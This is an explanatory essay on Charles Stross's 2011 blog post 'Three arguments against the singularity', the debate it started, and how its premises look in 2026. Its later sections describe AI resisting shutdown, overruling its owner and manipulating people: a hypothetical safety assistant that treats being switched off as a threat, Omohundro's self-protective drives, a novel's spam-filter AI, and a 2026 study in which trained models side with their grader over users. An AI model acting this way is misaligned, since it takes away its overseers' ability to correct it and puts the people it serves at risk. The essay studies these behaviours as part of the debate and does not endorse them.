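# Charles Stross's "Three arguments against the singularity" (2011)

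## The post, its author and the ideas it assumes

"Three arguments against the singularity" is a short essay that the British science fiction writer Charles Stross posted on his blog, Charlie's Diary, on 22 June 2011. The singularity is Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Stross thought it unlikely. He doubted that anyone would want to build a machine with a humanlike mind, he expected religious conflict over any attempt to copy people into computers, and he set aside the idea that we already live in a computer simulation as untestable. Bloggers, AI researchers and at least one economist argued about the essay for more than a week.

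### Stross and his readers

Stross lives in Edinburgh and published his first professional story in 1986. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) grew out of stories that ran in *Asimov's* from "Lobsters" (2001) to "Elector" (2004), according to *Charles Stross*, a December 2011 profile in Locus. The book follows one family through a century in which machines outpace people, and it was a finalist for the Hugo Award. By December 2011 Stross had won two Hugos for other work, and his social media profile (cstross) now lists three.

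Stross opened the 2011 post by complaining that readers of *Accelerando* wrote to him as a fellow believer, taking him for a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". The extropians were a movement, strongest in the 1990s, of optimists about using technology to escape human limits, and many of them were libertarians. Stross had been reading and joining their online discussions since the early 1990s, but he denied being either an extropian or a libertarian. His short answer to his correspondents was that Santa Claus doesn't exist. He also mocked the singularity as "the rapture of the nerds", a comparison to the evangelical belief that God will lift the faithful bodily into heaven.

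None of this was a sudden change of heart for Stross. *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2008), by the blogger Gerry Canavan, quotes a *Guardian* interview that describes the singularity as already "old hat" for him. Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) reported that the writer Michael Anissimov had objected to the rapture comparison in March 2009. Anissimov was a "singularitarian", someone who expected a singularity and wanted to help bring about a good one.

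Stross was still correcting readers in May 2026, fifteen years after the post. Writing as cstross on the forum Hacker News, he told them never to let anyone call *Accelerando* techno-optimistic or pro-AI, because by the end of the book the human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". His 2011 correction was about a different question, how likely the singularity is. A novelist can think the singularity a catastrophe and still think it likely, so readers can learn from the bleak ending how Stross felt about the prospect, but very little about how likely he thought it was.

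### Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom

Stross told readers to stop if they did not know three pieces of work, which he called the fertiliser of singularitarian science fiction.

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, published "The Coming Technological Singularity" in 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Stross was concerned with the step to superhuman intelligence from human-equivalent AI, meaning a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do, whatever it is like inside. He had explained that step in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans* (2001), a message to the Extropians' mailing list. The argument assumes that intelligence is a computational process and that people manage to build a machine that thinks as well as they do. The machine can then invent another like itself, as its builders did. Its owners can also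 add hardware to make it think faster, which produces what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human type of mind running much faster. Hard problems begin to be solved quickly (Stross's example was a cheap fusion reactor), but people can still follow what is going on. The real break comes only if higher kinds of intelligence are possible and a fast machine reaches one while trying to augment itself. After that, Stross wrote, we could understand events no better than the cat on his mouse mat could understand his posting.

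In 2001 Stross put the weak point of this chain near its end. He called the existence of higher-order intelligence "the big leap of faith" and said there was no evidence either way. Ten years later he attacked a much earlier link, the human-equivalent machine itself. This objection is more ambitious, because if that link fails, so do the steps that depend on it. But an argument about what sort of machines people want to buy doesn't rule out the other routes Vinge had considered, such as close connections between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. A commenter under the 2011 post observed that any advent of notably superhuman intelligence, even a purely biological one, would count as a singularity in Vinge's early sense.

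Several terms in the dispute have loose meanings. In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, and each improved version does so again. People call it a hard take-off if it takes hours to months, and a slow take-off if it takes years to decades. *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction for newcomers, separates the intelligence explosion from two other things called the singularity, which are an "event horizon" beyond which prediction fails (Vinge's sense) and a general acceleration of technological change. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity*, which recommended Stross's post on the day it appeared, defined the singularity as a break with history that comes from tying human consciousness to machines. Someone can easily reject one of these and expect another. In 2001, Stross expected technology as a whole to keep accelerating because, although each new technology follows an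 S-shaped curve that levels off, enough of these curves stacked together look much like an exponential.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, supplied the idea of mind uploading, which means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there. In his book *Mind Children* (1988) he imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The surgeon measures a thin layer of brain tissue, writes a program that reproduces its behaviour, checks the program against the living cells, and cuts the layer away, then repeats the process until the whole mind runs on the machine. The procedure makes sense only if a mind consists in what the brain does and not in what it is made of. Stross accepted this premise. Moravec's writing had drawn him to these ideas, and he wrote in 2011 that uploading was "not obviously impossible" except to someone who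 holds that mind and body are separate substances. In the 2001 message he had cited a first case, in which researchers connected simulated neurons to living ones from the nerve cluster that works a spiny lobster's stomach, and the hybrid produced realistic rhythms. Stross's word "uploading" overstated this result, since simulating a few cells is far from copying an individual animal's brain. Uploading matters to the singularity because it could lead to superhuman thought without anybody designing an AI. An uploaded person would keep their human motives and, on fast enough hardware, could think much faster than before, as one of the first commenters told Stross.

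The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. Ancestor simulations are simulations of earlier people detailed enough that those people are conscious. Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is very probably true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run such simulations, almost none of those that can run them run any significant number, or we are almost certainly living in one. A civilisation with enormous computing power could simulate its own past many times, so if even a small share of such civilisations did it, simulated people would vastly outnumber people with an ordinary history. Somebody who cannot tell from the inside which group they belong to should think they are probably in the larger one. Bostrom concluded only that anyone who denies we live in a simulation has to accept one of the other two claims, not that we do live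 in one. The simulation argument and the idea of a singularity both assume that computers could support minds and that somebody will one day have vast computing power, but a singularity could happen whether or not Bostrom is right.

### What Stross claims, and how firmly

Stross began by conceding that he could not prove that a human-equivalent AI would never bootstrap itself to something like godhood, that uploading would not work, or that we do or do not live in a simulation. Each proof would have to show that a highly complex activity nobody had really attempted was impossible. He could only guess how likely these things were, and he guessed that "the prospects aren't good".

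Stross argued that superhuman AI would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, and that people who pay for a machine do not want one that sleeps, sulks or has its own motives. He added that the ethics of creating and switching off conscious software might lead to tight restrictions on the research. He predicted that believers in an afterlife would fight uploading, and that minds shaped by evolution for life in a body would do badly without one. His objection to the simulation argument was that people inside a simulation could never test it. Only the argument about AI is mainly a reason to think that something will not happen. The uploading argument is largely about what would follow if the technology worked, and the objection to the simulation argument is about whether anyone could ever know if it is true.

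Stross then summarized his view much more confidently. He predicted no hard take-off, no slow take-off, nor "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". He expected increasingly attentive machines, with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He was less definite about uploading, which "we may eventually see", and said only that we cannot prove anything about the simulation. He did not rule these things out, but he thought it "unwise to live on the assumption that they're coming" within his lifetime. He was 46, so that meant roughly the next four decades.

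Stross's concession, forecast and advice differ greatly in strength. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity by 2050 at one in five cannot prove it impossible and would be foolish to plan a life around it, and so agrees with Stross's opening concession and closing advice. But that person has no grounds for saying it will not happen, still less for saying so without a date, as Stross did. The advice also leaves open what society should do, since a small chance of disaster can justify research into preventing it even when it would not justify anyone's giving up a pension. *Singularity linkage*, a round-up Futurismic published the following week, compared the risk to that of a rogue asteroid, which nobody should ignore but which ought to get a response in proportion to its probability.

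Stross never gave a probability. Five months earlier, the physicist Michael Nielsen had tried to supply one in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* In his judgement, a reasonable estimate of the chance of artificial intelligence, the first step in Vinge's argument, lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and an estimate of 0.01 would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet had. Stross's opening remarks are consistent with the low end of that range, but his flat forecast is consistent with it only if he had a separate reason to think that AI, once built, would never take off.

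Stross's other comments on these ideas are mixed. In an email to Alexander Kruel, a blogger asking well-known people about the risks of AI, he compared questions about self-improving AI to asking in 1901, when people were still debating whether powered flight was possible, about a flapping-wing aircraft that would eventually lay eggs. He said the question rested on a series of assumptions, each "invalid, or at least highly unlikely". But in the comments under his own post he wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", and that he was deathly tired of enthusiasts demanding to know how soon they could upload. Six months later he told Locus that AI, like faster-than-light travel and alien contact, was a stock science fiction device that was plausible to some degree but might never exist.

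Stross's critics interpreted him differently. Anissimov took him to believe that human-level AI is impossible, according to an excerpt in Futurismic's first round-up of the dispute, although Stross had written "unlikely" and had disclaimed any proof. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Stross on Singularity*, could not see that Stross disagreed much with thoughtful singularity fans. One reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought Stross clearly did disagree, since he placed both human-equivalent AI and uploads far beyond the foreseeable future. Another thought he simply found the topics fun to discuss and a poor basis for planning a life. This last reading fits his concession, his comment and his closing advice, but not his flat forecast, which is the only one of his claims that later events could plainly refute.

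### The exchange of June 2011

Kruel emailed both Stross and Hanson over the weekend of 18 and 19 June; Stross answered his questions and Hanson declined. On the evening of 21 June Hanson posted "The Betterness Explosion" on Overcoming Bias, giving his reasons to doubt a sudden runaway in machine intelligence. Stross published his post on 22 June and added a link to Hanson's. According to The New Atlantis, Anissimov replied on the Wednesday, which would be the same day. By 24 June Alex Knapp of *Forbes* had taken the sceptical side in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011), and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was arguing with him in the comments. Readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major concern, criticised the essay in detail, and Hanson wrote a direct answer to Stross. By 28 June a summary at IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, listed Hanson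 and Knapp as the sceptics against Anissimov and Goertzel. Stross called his post of the week before "a brief hit and run" in *Federov's Rapture*, a follow-up on the Russian religious roots of extropian thought.

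## First argument: whether human-equivalent AI would be built

Stross put his case against superhuman AI into a few sentences. It has five steps:

1. People who follow Vinge's programme reach superhuman AI in stages, and human-equivalent AI is one of the stages.
2. Human intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon of human physiology", and it lasted only because it helped our ancestors survive.
3. What helped a primate survive is of little use to a machine, or to people who have spent a lot of time and effort on a machine and want work out of it.
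4. So those people will leave out the human features they find annoying, and human-equivalent AI is unlikely.
5. So superhuman AI is unlikely as well.

Stross gave a reason why nobody would want human-like AI, meaning AI with a human sort of psychology, and then drew a conclusion about human-equivalent AI. The annoying features he listed were sleeping for roughly 30% of the time, being lazy or emotionally unstable, and having motives of one's own. None of these is an ability to do intellectual work. Vinge's route requires a machine that can do what a good engineer does, including designing a better machine, but it doesn't require the machine to have a human psychology.

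Stross didn't want a self-driving car that argued with him about where to go, or a robot housekeeper that spent its time watching contact sports on television. Both examples are objections to a machine having its own preferences, rather than to its being capable. The car's buyer wouldn't mind if it understood a mumbled instruction, worked out that the bridge must be shut, or could do his accounts. The housekeeper needs a wider range of abilities, since it has to tell rubbish from a child's drawing and guess what its owner would want in a case nobody mentioned. Stross himself wanted much of this, and hoped for computers that "can take hints" and don't need every instruction spelled out.

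If someone defended the argument by saying that human abilities come only with a human psychology, anyone who badly wanted the abilities would have a reason to accept the psychology too. A commenter under the post called this the traditional objection to Stross's argument, saying that driving a car or understanding language may require consciousness and a will, in which case people will build machines that have them. Someone in the thread doubted this objection because machines had already done half the things on the list without being conscious.

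An economic argument repairs Stross's case better. People want a driver, a translator and a cleaner, and if a separate program can do each job, nobody has to pay for one machine that does them all. Stross didn't spell this out, but it fits his forecast of attentive machines all around us. The economic argument also doesn't depend on confusing ability with temperament, and it can be tested against events.

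Another commenter told Stross that he had considered only AI built on a human template, and that self-improving AI of any kind sounded very hard. Stross agreed that it sounded hard, and said the human brain might be so highly optimised as "the operating system for a shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily tweak it. That is a fair reason to doubt that a copied brain would lead to something superhuman, but it doesn't apply to a machine that isn't copied from a brain.

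### Anissimov, Goertzel and Knapp

Anissimov disputed the step about physiology by asking whether engineers had needed to copy a bird to achieve flight, a fish to build a submarine, or a horse to build a car. According to IEET, Goertzel similarly argued that human-level general intelligence need not work as ours does or come about in the same way. The comparison with aircraft shows that copying nature isn't always necessary, but not that another method was available in 2011. The pioneers of flight could measure lift on a test wing, while AI researchers had no comparable measurement to guide them.

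Anissimov also rejected the step about demand. The New Atlantis quotes him telling Stross that "WE want AIs that do" try to raise themselves to a higher level, and "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." A commenter on Stross's blog claimed to know half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such an AI tomorrow. These are good replies to an argument about what most customers want, because one determined group could be enough, but that group would also need money. The day before, Anissimov had invited his readers to join a network for reducing existential risk by giving at least 5% of their income. If building human-equivalent AI was going to cost billions, donations of this kind wouldn't pay for it, and commercial demand would still matter.

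In *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* Knapp defended the link to biology. In an excerpt in Futurismic, he called it "magical thinking" to suppose that engineers could work around the brain when so much of human thought was still unknown. He later apologised for the phrase. He noted that apes, octopuses, dolphins and parrots can all reason to some degree, and that their intelligence differs from ours in kind as well as level. Knapp meant this as a warning about how little we understand, but the existence of several kinds of intelligence also counts against the view that only the human body can produce it.

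Knapp also cited the machines of the day. He wrote that chess programs were poor at long-term strategy, and that IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* largely by being quick on the buzzer and had done worse as the clues became more abstract. He expected our poor understanding of intelligence to hold AI back for centuries. This forecast assumes that people must understand intelligence before they can produce it. Developers later got around this lack of understanding by training large networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, which gave the networks abilities that nobody had designed individually.

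### Hanson's verdict and his own doubts

Although Hanson had his own doubts about a runaway, he called the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument" on Overcoming Bias. He said most thoughtful singularity fans would probably agree that designers of hand-coded AI would make it solicitous and leave out human failings where they could. According to him, they disagreed about when AI would appear, how fast it would improve, how local that growth would be and how fast the world economy would grow as a result. Growth is local if one machine or project pulls far ahead of everybody else, rather than thousands of firms improving together by buying and copying one another's advances.

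We can infer little about when AI will arrive, or how many companies will make it, from the fact that it will differ from people. A car that never argues about the route could arrive in 2015 or 2115, and one dominant company or fifty rivals could make it. Hanson was perhaps a little hard on Stross about timing, since weak demand would delay AI. But Stross had shown weak demand only for AI with moods and motives.

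Hanson had already debated runaway AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who took the prospect much more seriously, and their exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) "The Betterness Explosion" expressed Hanson's doubt through parody, likening the hope for a general theory of intelligence to the hope for a general theory of "betterness" that would make everything better at once. In a line quoted in the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allowed that theories of betterness could exist but thought them "unlikely to add great power". On this view, a mind improves through many separate fixes, each of which takes work, and no single insight makes it improve very quickly.

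One commenter called this a strawman. He wrote that a better cup of tea, a better car and a better girlfriend share no common mechanism, so the phrase "general theory of betterness" has no content and implies nothing about intelligence. Intelligence, he argued, might well depend on a few mechanisms, and improving them would improve performance on all sorts of tasks. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't settle whether such mechanisms exist or how far anyone can improve them.

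Other readers took up this practical question. One expected diminishing returns, because improving a complicated thing that already works is hard; even making the game *Starcraft 2* run 20% more efficiently would be a struggle. Another argued that a machine can't tell whether a cleverer design is sane or mad. On the other side, a reader suggested using trial and error to add some neurons to a mind in software, see whether it runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does. This answers part of the worry about judging a cleverer design, since testing the new version on mazes, proofs or code can show whether it performs better, though not whether it is sane.

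Hanson and Stross doubted different things. Hanson's argument counts against a hard take-off but has almost no bearing on whether human-equivalent AI will exist. It is compatible with a machine that equals people at everything and then gets steadily better.

### Naam's version

Ramez Naam, another science fiction novelist, returned to the argument about demand in a guest post on Stross's blog in February 2014. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hertling says singularity closer than appears, and a brief comment* (2014) recommended the post. In an updated version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam gave three obstacles to sentient AI: nobody was sure how to build it, there was "a huge lack of incentive", and it would bring ethical problems that no investor wanted. Like Stross, he used the example of a self-driving car, which if sentient might ask for a raise or refuse to drive into certain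 neighbourhoods. He wrote that Google Search was almost certainly the most profitable AI in the world, and that making it sentient would take a research project of unknown length for no obvious return.

Naam was more careful than Stross about what buyers want. He expected great demand for an AI secretary that could follow complex instructions and deal with other people, and he thought it could be "all artifice", without consciousness. Yet his opening summary said that very little work on *strong AI* was happening because incentives were lacking. A secretary that can handle any office task is already close to human-equivalent, whether or not it feels anything, so the demand Naam expected would be an incentive to build that kind of AI.

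The novelist William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that machines that think fast, pool their intelligence and have motives quite different from ours would be enough to make the future unknowable, even without an intelligence explosion. He was willing to call that a singularity.

Naam also argues against a hard take-off, separately from the point about incentives. In Naam's example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team builds an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team. The AI can do a design job twice as hard, so its successor is √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40%. The next gain is the square root of that, about 19%, and the gains keep shrinking. All the gains after the first AI, multiplied together, amount to one further doubling.

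The result depends heavily on the exponent. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power *k*, with *k* greater than 1, the later generations together multiply intelligence by 2 to the power 1/(*k* − 1). With *k* = 2 that is a factor of 2, as Naam found. With *k* = 1.5 it is 4, and with *k* = 1.1 it is 1,024. Growth levels off in every case, but that is little reassurance if intelligence first increases a thousandfold. Nobody knows the right value of *k*, or whether a single number can describe the difficulty. The model also ignores other ways an AI could speed up its research, such as running more copies of itself.

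Naam also gave a real example. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. The result was doubling at a roughly constant pace. For the same reason, he expected the first smarter-than-human AI to be no match for all the people and machines that had built it. The example is good evidence that a feedback loop need not cause runaway growth. But Intel's loop always included people, who didn't get faster with each generation of chips.

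### The premises in late 2026

By late 2026, machines without human-like bodies were doing intellectual work that very few people can do. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that on 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled that problem, a decades-old open question about infinite-dimensional spaces. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), that two OpenAI models broke unaided into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

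These results are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the physiology step in Stross's argument, on which intelligence of this order requires a body like ours. A weaker reading is still possible, because the models learned largely from what people had written and so could be said to depend on the products of embodied minds. That may be true, but a machine that acquired its abilities this way can still prove theorems, and Vinge's argument requires only that it have the ability.

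The models' abilities are still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. "Human-equivalent" is therefore an awkward label for models that surpass nearly everybody at some tasks and make mistakes on others that a child could do.

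Stross's claim about demand has held up less well. The economic repair implied a market of separate tools, and specialised programs do exist, but the leading companies have put their money into general systems. In an essay excerpted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), the writer Alberto Romero describes OpenAI and Anthropic as betting everything on agents that can program better AI systems. According to Romero, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind doubts that this route leads to AI as good as humans at everything, and favours "world models", systems that understand and simulate the physical world. The two camps disagree about method, but both want to build the general machine that Stross thought nobody would pay for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity". Because he sells AI, his statement is weak evidence that the singularity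 has arrived, but good evidence of what OpenAI is trying to build.

Forecasters still disagree about whether these systems will set off an intelligence explosion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published the same month. He gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. These are only two forecasters, but even Erdil's median date falls well within the four decades that Stross had in mind, and Erdil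 takes seriously the possibility of an explosion, which Stross ruled out.

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view closer to Stross's. They treat AI as a "normal technology", powerful but slow to spread because organisations take decades to restructure around it, as they did with electricity. This supports Stross's picture of gradual change, though his reason was that nobody would want human-equivalent AI.

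### Stross's milestones and his view of language models

Kruel had asked Stross in 2011 whether any milestone would lead him to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Stross gave two. The first was a good functional simulation of a human neuron, along with a working block-level model of the whole brain and the peripheral nervous system. He warned that hormones, the immune system and the brain's glial cells might complicate this. The second was a household robot that could clean the toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans. He said he would start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition if he were shown one.

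Brain simulations grew large before they were biologically accurate. Naam described one, run on an IBM supercomputer, with 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, roughly the scale of a cat's brain. It ran about 600 times slower than real time. Its neurons added up their inputs and fired, but they had no receptors for chemicals such as serotonin, and the model contained no glial cells, so it fell short on one of the points Stross had raised. The language models of 2026 were built without first achieving an accurate brain simulation. Their artificial "neurons" are simple arithmetic units, and nobody presents them as simulations of living cells.

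Household robots have a harder job than their owners might think. In an unfamiliar bathroom, a robot has to tell limescale from dirt on a toilet bowl that may not be white, and move whatever is stacked on the lid without throwing it away. In December 2025, Tim O'Reilly and Mike Loukides suggested that AI might match people at coding, text and video while remaining a normal technology for physical tasks. Pramod Chandrayan judged in an August 2026 essay, also excerpted on oook.info, that this was broadly what had happened. Chandrayan was assessing physical work in general rather than testing a particular robot, but the assessment gives Stross no cause for alarm yet.

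He was right that chores which look trivial are remarkably hard for machines. If he also thought machines had to master those chores before they could do everything else, he was wrong, since AI reached research mathematics first. But he had said only that human-level AI would follow soon after the robot, not that it couldn't come before.

Stross returned to the subject of the body in "On the non-use of AI in my writing process", a post that was circulating by 1 August 2026. He saw "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He wrote that large language models are word-association mechanisms with no body and no way to connect the text they manipulate with things in the world. He argued that people credit them with minds because humans evolved to look for intentions behind what they notice. Someone who sees lion droppings and no gazelles at the watering hole should assume lions are nearby, and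 readers similarly assume a text has a mind behind it. He cited Joseph Weizenbaum, who noticed this tendency in the 1960s when people talked to his simple chatbot ELIZA.

In 2011, Stross used the connection between mind and body (step 2) as part of his case that human-equivalent AI was unlikely to exist. In the 2026 post, he uses it to argue that machines which already exist are not people. He wrote that a machine may do one of the things people do without being a person. This separates being human-equivalent from being human-like, so the lack of a body is no longer a reason to expect that machines will fail to match us. His description also fits a program trained only on text better than it fits newer models, which take in images and operate computers. These models have some contact with the world, though whether it amounts to anything like embodiment, or has any bearing on sentience, is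 a separate question.

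## First argument: whether such machines would have motives of their own

Stross expected people to build machines without self-interest, and his 2011 post described one way they might do it. He took the idea from Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction novelist, and used it in his own novel *Rule 34*, which came out two weeks after the post. The idea is the most original part of the essay. If it works, even a conscious AI would have no motives that compete with ours.

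### A sense of self fixed on somebody else

Stross suggested that consciousness seems to be a mechanism for modelling what goes on inside a body. Most people apply it to their own body. But some people with brain damage, from cancer or an injury, attach their sense of identity to an object outside themselves, and others are convinced that they are dead while knowing that their body is alive and moving around. If a mind need not identify with its own body, an engineer might be able to choose what an AI identifies with. A household AI could then treat its owner as its self, feel the owner's needs as its own, and have no other needs to weigh against them. In *Charles Stross's RULE 34*, the novelist Rudy Rucker (2013) quotes the novel's version of this idea, in which AI programs "project the seat of their identity onto you" and what people really want is "identity amplification".

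Stross inferred that such an AI might endanger its owner by accident but would no more attack them deliberately than we would shoot ourselves in the head. He thought it no more likely to raise itself to a higher intelligence with different motives than your right hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off without you. He therefore forecast "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", and thought we would risk disaster only "if we harbour self-destructive impulses".

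The medical cases support only part of Stross's argument. They show that a mind can be badly wrong about what it is, but not that it will take care of whatever it believes itself to be. Doctors call the belief that one is dead Cotard's delusion, after the French neurologist Jules Cotard, who described it in 1880. His patient thought she had no need to eat, and she starved. Her sense of self had changed, and she had also stopped looking after herself.

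Schroeder's own views raise a similar doubt. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, a guest post on Stross's blog seven weeks after Stross's own, Schroeder (2011) wrote that "consciousness is the passenger, and values are the driver", and that our physical form ultimately determines our values. If he is right, changing what an AI is conscious of as itself won't change what it tries to do. Engineers would have to build in care for the owner separately, and it isn't clear what redirecting the AI's sense of self would then add.

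Commenters objected to the comparison with shooting oneself. One pointed out that suicide is not rare. It kills more than 700,000 people a year worldwide. Another said that people avoid harming themselves because they evolved to, and that an AI wouldn't necessarily have the same aversion. People also smoke, skip their medicine and drive when tired, so an AI that looked after its owner only as well as owners look after themselves would offer fairly modest protection.

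The same commenter asked why Stross thought the right hand was a good comparison, since a hand can't leave. The commenter added that cells sometimes do escape the body's control, as cancer, and kill their host. Cancer cells don't want anything, so they are a poor model of a disloyal servant, but the point about leaving is a good one. An assistant that books the plumber, argues with the insurer and pays the bills has to form plans all day, which a hand can't do, and the more of this it can do, the less it resembles a hand.

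It may also be hard to keep an AI's sense of self fixed on someone else. A commenter noted that some biologists think human self-awareness is a by-product of our ability to model other people's minds, so an AI that became very good at understanding its owner might start to understand itself. Rucker thinks it would be fairly easy to give a capable program a conscious self. The programmer would add a symbol for the program, a running picture of that symbol in the world, and a record of the program's feelings as it watches. His proposal is speculative, but if a self is that easy to produce, designers who didn't want one would have to prevent it from forming.

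### Goals without a self

A bigger problem with Stross's design is that a machine can pursue a goal without any sense of self. Some goals are instrumental, meaning that an agent pursues them because they help it achieve other goals. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, improve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. A commenter made a short version of this argument to Stross, and added that an AI whose basic goal didn't require keeping people alive might find a better use for their atoms.

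Suppose a household assistant has the job of keeping its owner safe. He is eighty, lives alone, and has a 5% chance of dying from a fall in the coming year with the assistant off, but only 2% with it on, because it can call an ambulance. If the assistant ranks plans by his chance of survival, any plan in which it stays on will score three percentage points higher than the same plan with it off. The calculation doesn't include the assistant's own interests. The same reasoning favours better sensors, a second copy in case the first one fails, an upgrade that predicts falls earlier, and control of the front door when the steps are icy. By the assistant's measure, the owner endangers himself if he tries to switch it off.

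Fixing the program's sense of self on the owner wouldn't change this. Switching the program off would still lower his chance of survival, and the program would now regard that as a threat to itself. Stross wrote that the AI would perceive our needs as its own, but people's needs and wishes often differ. The owner may wish to visit a friend when he needs to stay off the icy steps. An assistant that acts on his needs might overrule his wish, which his own hand would never do.

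The designers could instead tell the program to do whatever the owner currently asks, including switching itself off. That is closer to what Stross meant by a hand and avoids much of the trouble, but it protects the owner less, since on a bad day he might tell it never to call an ambulance. If the designers judge the program by how satisfied he is, it may score as well by flattering him as by helping him.

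Omohundro's argument applies to some machines more than others. One of Stross's commenters proposed the thermostat as the simplest conscious thing, because it responds to its surroundings. A thermostat has a goal of a sort, but it never defends itself, because it can't represent the possibility that somebody will unplug it. A self-driving car on a single trip could perhaps represent that possibility, but a spare copy of itself would do little to help it finish the trip. The argument gets stronger as people give machines longer and more open-ended jobs.

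Stross's novel *Rule 34* contains a better objection to his design than anything in the thread. The review in Strange Horizons explains that the book is largely about spam and how to get it past filters. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, the AI in the book is a spam filter that has run amok, and it isn't self-aware in the usual sense. It builds models of individual people to find spammers and con artists, and to work out who might be induced to get rid of them. To do the job it was made for, it then manipulates what these people see and encourages paranoia in the less stable ones, a method its makers would never have approved.

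The novel's AI also attaches its identity to the wrong person. One of Farrell's readers couldn't see why it would choose a man it knew to be a psychopath, when he was the sort of person it was supposed to work against. Another suggested that the AI was both targeting him and using him. Farrell thought manipulation this precise was unlikely ever to happen, and took the book as a comment on the present rather than a prediction. But the plot doesn't depend on an AI that wants power for itself, and Stross wrote the novel before he said that disaster would require self-destructive impulses on our part.

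### Whose needs the machine serves

His forecast also treats "we" as one person. A man who wants to kill his neighbour isn't being self-destructive, and a machine that takes his needs for its own has no separate point of view from which to refuse. Most people would want even Stross's uncomplaining car to argue with a driver who told it to plough into a crowd. A human servant can walk out or call the police, but giving a machine a redirected self deliberately removes that safeguard.

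A commenter imagined every hacker having a highly capable AI on the desktop in about 2060, and wrote that even if the AI had no evil motives, plenty of people would supply them. Someone replied that other hackers and governments would have their own AIs to stop it. This may work where defence is about as easy as attack, but it is less likely to work in a field like biology, where one release of a dangerous organism could do enormous harm before anybody responded. The first commenter expected an arms race anyway, funded mostly by the military.

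Conflicts also arise between people who mean no harm. Suppose a couple share a household assistant, and one of them asks where the other has been. If the assistant's sense of self is fixed on the person asking, it has every reason to answer, but if it is fixed on both of them, it has two sets of needs and no way to choose between them. The assistant can't derive a privacy rule from its devotion to its owners, so the manufacturer, a court or a parliament will have to write one. The developers of today's chatbots already write such rules, and their products refuse some user requests. These systems therefore serve at least two parties, the user and the company, and in principle also protect outsiders.

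A machine could also do harm by serving one person too well. In the comments, Stross raised the possibility of a "lovebot", an emotionally satisfying companion that could read its partner's unspoken wishes, and called it one of the less explored threats to the survival of the species. Another commenter expected AIs to take over by giving good advice, because people who followed it would tend to succeed and those who didn't would tend to fail. The AI in this scenario never disobeys anyone, but if its owner always approves what it recommends, it is hard to say which of them serves the other.

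### Evidence from 2026

Stross's forecast was a good description of how people use AI. More than a billion people now use it, mostly by asking for something and getting it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, found that practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. A machine that helps someone word a letter to the landlord is very close to the solicitous machines Stross described in the post. His critics could accept all this because they worried about what more capable systems might do when nobody was checking each step.

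One commenter in 2011 had a simpler plan than Schroeder's. The commenter thought that if people programmed a machine to seek being told "good robot" and avoid being told "bad robot", they would have nothing to worry about, however intelligent it became. Developers now do something rather like this with reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

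In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, working with OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, studied how training affects a model's loyalties. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it would follow. Later versions sided more with the grader. The researchers created the conflict artificially, so the result doesn't show how often finished products behave this way, and a model can seek high scores without wanting anything for itself. But the "good robot" plan looks much weaker, since a model trained with rewards may learn to pursue them even when that conflicts with good service.

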